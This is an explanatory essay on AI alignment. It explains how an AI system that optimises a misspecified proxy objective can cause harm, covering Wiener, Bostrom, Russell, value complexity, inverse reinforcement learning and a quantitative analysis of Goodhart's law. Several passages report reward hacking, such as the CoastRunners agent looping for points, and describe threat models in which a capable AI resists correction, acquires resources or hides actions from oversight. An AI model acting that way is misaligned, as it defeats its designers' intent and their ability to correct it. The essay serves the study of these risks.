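# Why an AI that follows its objective exactly can cause a catastrophe when the objective only approximates human values

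## What does it mean for a system to follow its objective exactly and still do harm?

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually give it an objective, such as a score to raise, a rule to follow or an instruction to carry out. The objective seldom matches exactly what they want, so a system can succeed at it while damaging what they hoped to gain. This is one of the central problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some alignment researchers argue that a powerful enough system could cause a catastrophe this way without malfunctioning.

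In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory runs as programmed, without a malfunction, and produces an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt.

An *objective* is the score, rule or instruction that people build or train a system to satisfy. In the factory, it is the number of bottles. The *optimiser* is the control program, which looks for the way of running the plant that gives the highest count. The owner's *intended values* are what he actually wants, whether or not he could put it into words. He wants a solvent business, workers who get home at night and a river he can still fish in, which he would hardly think to mention. Because all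 of that is harder to measure than the number of bottles, the bottle count serves as a *proxy*, an objective that people use in place of intended values they cannot fully state or measure. Any difference between the objective and the intended values is *misspecification*.

Wiener's factory owner made a crude mistake, which he could have fixed by programming the factory to maximize profit. The factory would then not pile up unsold stock, but it might still dump its waste into the river. Much of the dispute over the wider argument is about whether fixes like this always leave another problem to fix, and how much it matters if they do.

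In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe that almost any autonomous system combines a specified goal with an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for that goal. Research mostly improves the algorithm, on the assumption, often unstated, that better optimisation gives users more of what they want. They accept this assumption when the goal covers everything the user cares about. Their counterexample is software that ranks videos and posts by user engagement, when what people care about includes truthfulness and time well spent. They hold that this mismatch contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction.

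### From Wiener's factory to Russell's variables

Wiener used the factory example to make a point about speed. Some people held that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and so always stays open to correction. Wiener replied that checkers programs of the time could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of playing and training. A machine that people can correct in principle, he argued, may act too fast for them to correct it in time, just as a driver with good brakes still hits a wall he sees too late. If people use a machine with whose operation they "cannot efficiently interfere", they must make certain that the purpose they give it is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning applies to machines that people cannot stop in time. Where they can step in early, a wrong purpose wastes only some bottles. Wiener's graver case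 was a learning machine trained on war games to conduct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, extended the worry to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine would be far more capable than any Wiener discussed. In Bostrom's example, which became the best known in the subject, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paper-clip factories and resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom used the example to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, and to show what might follow if a well-meaning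 team of programmers made a big mistake.

Bostrom's "false utopia" illustrates an objective that only approximates human values. It is a state of affairs that people might now judge desirable, but in which something essential to human flourishing has been irreversibly lost. This example fits better than his more famous one about paper clips, because nobody would confuse making paper clips with human values.

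In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a situation. He argued that a system optimising it will often set the other variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved because his wish made no exception for food.

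Suppose four variables describe the factory: bottles made, cash in the bank, the workers' hours of rest and the cleanliness of the river. The objective depends only on the first, so n is 4 and k is 1. Each further bottle uses up some cash, some rest and some clean water. The optimiser gives these a weight of zero, so one more bottle counts as a gain however much of them it uses up, and production continues until the cash runs out. None of this requires ill will or consciousness. In the fuller quotation in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell attributes the danger to "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" rather than to consciousness.

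### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned one

In all these stories the machine does what people told it to do. A system can also go wrong by learning to pursue something different from the objective engineers trained it on. Researchers call a wrong objective *outer* misalignment and a wrongly learned one *inner* misalignment. The paper-clip story has been used to illustrate both. Most people take it to be about a machine that someone ordered to make paper clips. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the entry credits with first mentioning the machine, has since said that he meant it to illustrate the second problem. In his version, people gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans.

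Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to the belief that training delivers what engineers specified: the *objective satisfaction assumption*. Their definition is strict. Take the loss of a model, a number that is lower the better the model does, over the whole range of situations that it will meet in use. The assumption holds if the model that comes out of training has the lowest loss of any function whatever. They then split the shortfall into parts:

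loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample in place of the world. Optimisation error remains because training stops before it reaches the best fit. Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails in all realistic settings, and by their definition it plainly does. (They treat each error as zero or more, which isn't quite right for the last: stopping early sometimes leaves a model that does better in the world than an exact fit to the sample would. That does not rescue the assumption.)

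But this definition is so strict that a single misclassified photograph counts as failure, and a model that narrowly misses the optimum may still be aiming at the objective for practical purposes. The estimation error is the one to worry about. Maier and colleagues describe a vision model that had learned to associate foliage with insects. On training pictures in which insects sit on leaves, finding the insect and finding the leaves earn much the same score, so training does little to separate the two. The model may then fail when an insect appears on an unusual background.

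In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers rewarded an AI player for hitting checkpoints, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards without ever finishing the race. The player had learned its objective very well, but it could score highly without racing well, so better training would only have made it circle more efficiently. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal objective in a way its designers did not want.

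The line between a wrong objective and imperfect training can blur. Maier and colleagues point out that a finite training sample specifies the objective only for the situations it contains, so one can count estimation error as another source of misspecification. Still, the argument here is about the wrong objective. It assumes perfect training, which engineers don't have in practice, and concludes that the system can still be dangerous.

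### The argument in five steps

The points that Wiener, Bostrom and Russell made combine into a five-step argument. Maier and colleagues make a similar argument, but theirs involves both faults and ends by calling for limits on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Each step below includes what must be true for it to hold.

1. The objective is an approximation of the intended values. This needs people to be unable to state in full what they want, or at least very unlikely to manage it. Russell, in the journal *Daedalus*, expects the usual way of building AI, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective, to become untenable in real-world use because of the difficulty of specifying objectives "completely and correctly". Nobody has to have blundered, since a careful and close approximation is still an approximation. There does have to be something for the objective to approximate,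 and that is less obvious than it sounds. Maier and colleagues write the developer's true goal as a single function, and then grant that even one person rarely has a coherent function of that kind.

2. The system searches widely and well. A feeble optimiser with a bad objective mostly wastes electricity. The argument needs a system that considers options its makers never considered, predicts their consequences accurately, and chooses by score and not by what people customarily do. The essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has the example of a request to get one's aged mother out of a burning building. It would not occur to a human helper to blow the building up, so it does not occur to the person asking to rule that out. A system that searches every way of getting her out will come across the explosives.

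3. The highest-scoring option lies where the approximation and the values part. It isn't enough for such options to exist somewhere. Something has to draw the search towards them. *Edge instantiation*, an essay on this tendency, considers a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces: the way to get the most faces is to make each one as small as possible, so the winning design looks nothing like the smiles its makers had in mind. How general is this? The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls Russell's remark "not immediately obvious". Its author finds the remark likely to be true where maximising pushes the variables in the objective to values that would not arise naturally, and less clear where those variables need only take plausible values. So the step needs an objective that keeps rewarding more, and a world in which more of it costs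 something that the objective omits. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once it becomes a target, is the general form of the claim.

4. The effects are large and hard to reverse. Wiener's factory can satisfy everything so far and ruin one man. To get from a bankruptcy to a catastrophe, the system must be able to act on a very large scale, and the damage must outrun repair. It could do so through sheer speed, as Wiener feared, or because the system prevents people from repairing it. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be powerful enough to thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because both help with almost any objective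 (researchers call these instrumental goals). The Future of Life Institute quotes him on the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objective. That describes a possibility, and the argument needs it to be a likely one.

5. People must therefore plan their control of the system beforehand. If the damage cannot be undone, correction cannot wait until the error shows. Wiener pointed out that the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned while he looked up the charm to stop the broom. A charm ready to hand may not be enough either. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are: people may have an off switch and lack the information that would tell them to use it. The step needs some preparation that works in advance where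 reaction would come too late. Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, because in their view nobody can locate beforehand the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. Whatever the preparation is, it has to work while the objective is wrong. A safeguard that relies on a correct objective will fail in the one case for which people need it.

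## Why can human values not be stated exactly?

The five-step argument begins with the claim that people cannot fully state what they want. This could be true for two reasons. A value may be definite but too long or too tacit for anyone to write down, just as most people can hear that a sentence in their own language is wrong but few could write out the grammar. In that case, better data or a better learning method should bring the objective closer to the value. Or people may not have decided what they want, in which case somebody has to decide. An engineer who types in a number has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

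### Many values and no fixed exchange rate

The *complexity of value* is the thesis that no short formula captures what people care about. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum, states this as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that outputs them is long. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and it ends in "etc." because there may be many more. One hypothesis in the entry is that natural selection left people with separate drives that persist regardless of why they evolved, so nobody should expect them to reduce to one thing.

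A list of a few dozen items is not long, though. If values are complex, most of the length must come from spelling out what each item means and how much of one is worth how much of another. The entry also allows that the values that matter morally might form a smaller, manageable set. (Complexity is a different claim from the fragility of value, on which a small omission ruins the result. A very long description could still tolerate a few mistakes.)

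The trade-offs are hard to specify because the value of one good can depend on how much people have of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called discontinuity: once people have enough of one good, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. Someone with plenty to eat might prefer a little more freedom to any number of extra loaves of bread, but prefer the bread when starving. An objective that adds up bread and freedom with constant weights will get one of these preferences wrong. The designer can make the weights vary with how much food a person has, but must then specify how much is enough.

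What people value also depends on context. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for vases. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the right size of that penalty depends on the situation. It should be low if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need and nobody cares about the vase. It should be higher if the vase is sacred and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Nobody can list all such cases beforehand.

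### What a threshold does to "avoid harm"

Many of the words people use to state their values also have borderline cases. Waiting in pain for one minute is hardly a harm and waiting ten hours plainly is, but no particular minute turns the wait into a harm. A computer that must act on the word "harm" needs an exact cutoff. Medical triage, in which staff decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone, illustrates the drawbacks of such a cutoff.

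Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and turns "avoid harm" into a rule that software can apply: the bed goes to a patient whose risk of dying within a day is at least 20 per cent. Patient A has a risk of 21 per cent, which the bed would lower to 20. Patient B has a risk of 19 per cent, which the bed would lower to 4. Under the rule, A gets the bed. In 100 such cases, this would prevent one death on average, compared with 15 if B got the bed.

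The hospital can replace that bad rule with one that ranks patients by how much the bed lowers their risk, which puts B ahead of A. But the new rule also puts a third patient, whose risk would fall by 16 points, ahead of B, even though she would survive with a severe disability and has told her family that she does not want that. The hospital might then count years of life, weighted by their quality. Britain's National Health Service uses a measure of this sort, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY (Eckersley, 2019, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*). The QALY accounts for disability, but somebody has to decide how much worse a year with the disability is, and the measure tends to favour the young, who have more years to gain. Each new rule accounts for something the previous one missed, but the vagueness moves into a new number, such as the weight given to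 a year with a disability.

All of these rules also remove the option of treating a close case as uncertain. A nurse who finds 19 and 21 per cent too close to call can look at both patients again or fetch a senior doctor. The software gives the same answer at 21 per cent as at 90, although its estimate of risk may be several points out. A hospital may still sensibly choose a threshold, because thresholds are quick, treat like cases alike, and are hard for staff to bend for a friend. But it would be wrong to conclude that "harm" had always meant a risk of 20 per cent.

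### When neither option is better

Conflicts between values make it harder to believe that people have an exact value in mind that only needs to be written out. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how policymakers might allocate donated livers. Offering each liver over a wider area gives sicker patients a chance and makes regions more equal, but the liver travels further and is more likely to be damaged. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and could discard any that another policy beat on every measure. Among the rest, every gain on one measure meant a loss on another, and the researchers left the choice to the policymakers. Once the policymakers have chosen, software can easily rank patients, for instance by urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance, with the penalty standing in for the whole argument about fairness and lives.

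The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options need not be equal even when neither is better, so careful thought may not show one policy to be best or several to be exactly equal. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the accountant would make accounting the better career. For many people it wouldn't, so the careers were not equal. Chang calls such options *on a par*, and in *Human in the Loop!* she describes them as different in kind but "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Two values, unlike two lengths, need not compare as more, less or equal, according to Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026).

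Ignorance may not be the cause. Wang takes Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He might still be torn even if he knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that there is always a right answer that the chooser doesn't know. Others accept that the options are not equal but think they are incomparable, and *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that one of Chang's arguments assumes a principle that almost rules out incomparability. These objections may defeat her case for a fourth relation. But the small-improvement test is a problem for a designer on any of these views except the epistemicists', because a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. As Wang points out,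 such a function presupposes *completeness*, the assumption that every pair of options has a ranking, so it ranks options even where a person has no ranking.

Keeping the objectives separate does not help much. A program can list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but by Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on that list because each offers something the other lacks. The list therefore doesn't show which choices are hard and which are absurdly easy. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Wang is happy to toss a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though Chang thinks that two options being on a par is never enough by itself to justify a coin toss.

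Researchers disagree more generally about what rewards can do. David Silver and colleagues, in *Reward is enough* (2021), hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), proved that the standard kind of reward, a single number that depends only on the current step, cannot express most tasks of the kinds named in their title. The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, because a reward might be enough to make a system intelligent and still be unable to express what its users want from it.

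### Four principles that cannot all hold

In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them, philosophers have proved that some widely held principles conflict. Eckersley draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which involves four principles:

- *Quality*: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
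- *Dominance addition*: it does not make things worse to benefit everyone who exists and add more people whose lives are worth living.
- *Inequality aversion*: if enough badly off people live alongside a happy few, it is at least as good for the same number of people to share one equal level, even a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: of two populations of the same size, one is better if all its members are equally well off and better off than everybody in the other.

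Suppose the happy population in the quality principle is a thousand people at a welfare level of 100. Under dominance addition, raising them to 101 and adding a million people at level 1 is no worse. Under inequality aversion, putting everyone at level 2 instead is at least as good, if a million is enough. Under egalitarian dominance, raising everyone to level 3 is better. About a million people with lives barely worth living now rank above the original thousand, which the quality principle rules out. No complete ranking can respect all four principles, so more careful drafting cannot remove the conflict. Eckersley argues that a system that learns from human feedback inherits the same conflict, because supervisors hold these principles and will choose between pairs of outcomes accordingly.

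A designer could escape the contradiction by giving up a principle. Some philosophers accept that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives can be better than a small happy one. Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people are so far from agreement, and proposes making the objective itself uncertain. One way is to let the objective return "cannot compare" for some pairs. At least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would imply an answer to it. Another way is to attach a probability to each comparison. The four judgements cannot all be true, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n.

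A system with an objective like this could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask. Eckersley admits that asking is not ideal, and neither is waiting or picking at random. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. How the system uses its uncertainty matters a lot, because if it scores every outcome under each candidate objective and maximises the average, it is again following one complete ranking.

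Few systems today decide how many people should exist, but Eckersley argues that software that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests already trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility on a smaller scale. That seems right, though the theorem doesn't show how much damage a wrong trade-off would do in such software.

### Values that move, and people who disagree

People's stated values change depending on how someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, collect several findings of this kind. In one experiment by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. In another study, the order of the questions affected how people judged their own values. An objective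 built from such answers therefore depends partly on the questionnaire. Perhaps people have settled values that careful questioning would reveal, or perhaps they form their values while answering, in which case the questionnaire's designer has influenced them.

People's values differ, so "human values" may not refer to any one thing. In triage, the patient, the family and the hospital's accountant can each have a clear but different view of how a bed should be used. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a classic result from economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can be based only on people's own assessments of their welfare, so somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, therefore treats the choice of whose values a system serves as a separate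 source of misalignment. A transparent system that does exactly what its owner wants can still serve its owner at the expense of everyone else it affects. He notes that in predictive policing, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

The usual alignment methods do not settle whose view should prevail. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of the three gives people good enough reason to believe a controversial output or enough political legitimacy to impose it. Even a single person may apply more than one standard. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, point to evidence that people do not always judge a machine as they would judge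 a human in the same position, so they may not want the machine to do what a good person would do.

### Why watching people does not settle it

If people cannot state their values, a machine might infer them from what people do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's values, even for an observer who knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

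"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" models a person as a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and knows that p(R) = π. This is like knowing the product of two numbers and having to work out the factors. Any reward function fits the behaviour, because some planner would turn it into π.

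Take the nurse who gives the bed to patient B. She may want her patients to live and be good at her job. Or she may want them to die and be so perversely irrational that she always picks the action that serves this wish worst. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with the opposite reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the two accounts predict exactly the same actions. Asking the nurse would not help by itself, since her answer is one more piece of behaviour and both accounts predict it.

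Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second account, absurd as it is, because the two accounts differ by little more than a pair of minus signs and so have about the same Kolmogorov complexity. Simplicity also favours accounts that nobody would take seriously, such as that the nurse wants nothing and just behaves as she does, which is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account must also include the size and shape of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the sensible account is therefore longer, but they do not prove it. Their formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to make any chosen description short.

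People constantly learn what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation. A machine would need such assumptions too, and errors in them would become errors in its objective. The result would hold even if the nurse's values were perfectly definite, so it shows that values are hard to infer but leaves open whether people always have definite values. Inferring preferences correctly would still not be enough. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that philosophers increasingly question the assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. For example, a smoker may prefer a cigarette and still want to quit.

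### Contracts, and the case for judgement

Lawyers and economists have worked with a version of this problem for decades. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why people routinely can't write one. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People fail to foresee circumstances, drafting costs money, and some terms are useless because no court could check them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill it sensibly. The designers of a reward function face similar limits. They fail to think of some side effects, engineering costs money, and no known technique can train a system to pursue certain goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that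 misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts work because courts and customs supply the missing terms. A worker hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract pays only for moving boxes. She expects that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

Good conduct does not require an exact statement of values. People live tolerably well by rules such as "drive carefully" and "act in the child's best interests", which nobody has ever made precise. But these rules rely on the person applying them, who knows roughly what others would condemn, can notice that a case is odd, and can ask someone. A formal objective leaves no room for this judgement. A court can settle a dispute over a broken vase that the contract didn't mention, but an AI system whose reward function omits vases loses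 no reward by breaking one. Human judgement is also not fully reliable, since it varies with culture and the order of questions, and courts mostly act after the damage, which is good enough when money can compensate for the loss.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to give machines something like the box-mover's judgement. They think that writing a community's norms into a system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, so they propose building systems that predict what a community would treat as wrong and count that against an action. Language models have made this prediction much more practical. But predicted disapproval is itself a proxy for wrongdoing, and a system could keep it low by hiding what it does.

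## Why does harder optimisation make a small error worse?

A slightly wrong proxy can work well when people use it to compare a few ordinary options, but do harm when a system searches millions of options for the highest score. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores. It increases when the process searches more options or is more selective among them. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which more pressure still raises the score but makes the outcome worse by the intended values.

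This can happen even with a scorer that is nearly always right. Suppose a language model writes answers and a second program scores them. Out of every 100 answers, 49 are good and worth 9 points to the user, 50 are mediocre and worth 6, and one is a fluent fake worth nothing. The program scores the good answers 7, the mediocre ones 5 and the fake 8. Across all the answers, score and worth have a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A system now draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a common method called best-of-N.

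| Answers drawn | Average score of the answer kept | Average worth of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The scoring program is the same in all three rows. Four draws rarely include the fake, so the system usually keeps a good answer. A hundred draws include at least one fake 63 per cent of the time, and when they do, the system keeps the fake.

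### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known version, about measures that become targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

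- *Regressional*: the measure mixes the goal with noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses lucky noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team picks its players by height alone. It gets tall players, but they will tend to be less outstanding at basketball than they are in height.
- *Extremal*: selection leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop matching the damage.
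- *Causal*: somebody raises the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people or systems, with goals of their own, exploit the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

These mechanisms often occur together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the extremal mechanism in language models. Strong optimisation moves a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of the causal mechanism. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, an evaluator may learn to reward length, and padding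 then raises the score without improving the answer. The 2022 paper treats the models of its time as too weak for adversarial strategies, but warns that later models might be capable of them.

Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid the regressional effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both can be right, because a coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can avoid disappointment by lowering his expectations, but if he lowers them in the same proportion for everyone, he will still pick the same players. In this mild case, the noise makes his team somewhat less skilled, but picking taller players still gets him better ones on average.

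### Why high scores select for large errors

To see when selection does harm, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where M is the score, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. This treats what people want as a single number, which is already a generous assumption. An option can reach a very high M through a high G, a high ξ or both, so selecting on M raises the average error along with the average goal.

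If G and ξ are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, each accounts on average for a fixed share of a score's distance above the mean. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, the goal accounts for 81 per cent (0.9 squared) and the error for 19 per cent. An option that scores 10 points above the mean is then on average 8.1 points better than usual, and one that scores 20 points above it is 16.2 points better. The expected error doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 points, but the expected improvement in the goal doubles too, so selecting harder still gives better results on average.

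Many goals have a ceiling, however. A patient, for example, can't be more than fully cured. Here G runs from 0, for a worthless option, to 1, for a perfect one. To score 10, the perfect option needs an error of 9 and the worthless one needs an error of 10. How much more likely the perfect option is to score 10 depends on how many times more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10. The table gives that ratio for three error distributions. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1.

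| How errors are spread | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 13,000 | 290 million |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (density falls as 1/x⁴) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, an extreme score is overwhelming evidence of a good option. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. The power law has a *thick* or *heavy tail*, which means the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Huge errors are then hardly rarer than large ones, so a huge score gives almost no information about the goal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general pattern for cases where the goal's value has limits and the errors are independent of it. As best-of-N draws more options, the expected goal value of the chosen option approaches its maximum if errors are normal, levels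 off below it if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average of options picked at random if they have heavy tails.

### How narrowly is it safe to select?

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the options that score highest on M. When the goal and the discrepancy between M and G are both normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero as the selected fraction shrinks, but extremely slowly. They roughly estimate that a correlation that starts at 0.99 holds up until the selected fraction is smaller than about one in 50 billion.

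When errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded, the correlation between the goal and the score (goal plus error) can turn negative among the selected options. For example, suppose errors above any level x average 1.5x, and only options that score at least 3 are admitted. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2, so admitted options of this kind have an average error of 3 and an average score of 4. A worthless option, with a goal value of 0, needs an error of at least 3, so the admitted ones score 4.5 on average, higher than the options with some value. As selection narrows, the expected goal value first rises, then drops sharply to what it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *strong* Goodhart's law, and use *weak* for cases where further selection is merely useless.

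They draw from this a rule of thumb for the narrowest safe selection, which depends only on the overall correlation ρ:

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, the limit √(1/ρ² − 1) is 0.484, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang print as 49 per cent, so anybody using the measure should keep about half of the candidates. At 0.99, the limit is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which nobody could expect from a measure of human welfare.

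These figures assume a thick-tailed discrepancy that is independent of the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive them for a goal with an upper limit. The rule also leaves out a factor that depends on how thick the tail is, so it is only approximate even when the assumptions hold. If the goal has a thick tail too, the problem appears only under much harder optimisation. In one of their examples, with an error 1/256 as large as the goal's own variation, the rule would put the limit near one option in 256, but the strong effect appears only at about one in four million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the discrepancy's, M becomes an excellent guide among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether the rule is robust.

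El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user comes to like whatever it has shown him. The measure underestimated this drift, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The best of 100,000 candidate algorithms reached 56,539 on the goal, but the one with the highest measured score reached only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that the algorithm with the highest measured score can do very badly on the goal even when the measure and the goal are well correlated.

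### When the worst options have the largest errors

As long as errors are independent of the goal, selecting too hard is at worst no better than a random draw. In the example of the fluent fake, selection did worse than a random draw because the worst answer had the largest error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking its average and spread would reveal no problem. Only the tail of the error distribution differs, and it is thicker for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

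*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence more systematically. It calls the effect *benign* if the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum, *weak* if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if the expected goal falls to its minimum. This definition of *strong* is stricter than the 2024 one, which required only that the goal decline.

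Their benign case has a goal and a discrepancy that are jointly normal but may depend on each other. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the discrepancy and c for their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. For a high threshold m,

expected goal among options scoring above m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal has variance a = 1, the discrepancy has variance b = 0.25 and the two are independent, the goal makes up 80 per cent of the threshold. A covariance c of 0.2 lowers this to 73 per cent, and one of −0.2 raises it to 94 per cent. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive. The fraction is positive whenever a + c is, and a + c is the covariance of the goal with the measure. So if the goal and the measure are jointly normal and start out positively correlated, optimising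 the measure harder never becomes harmful.

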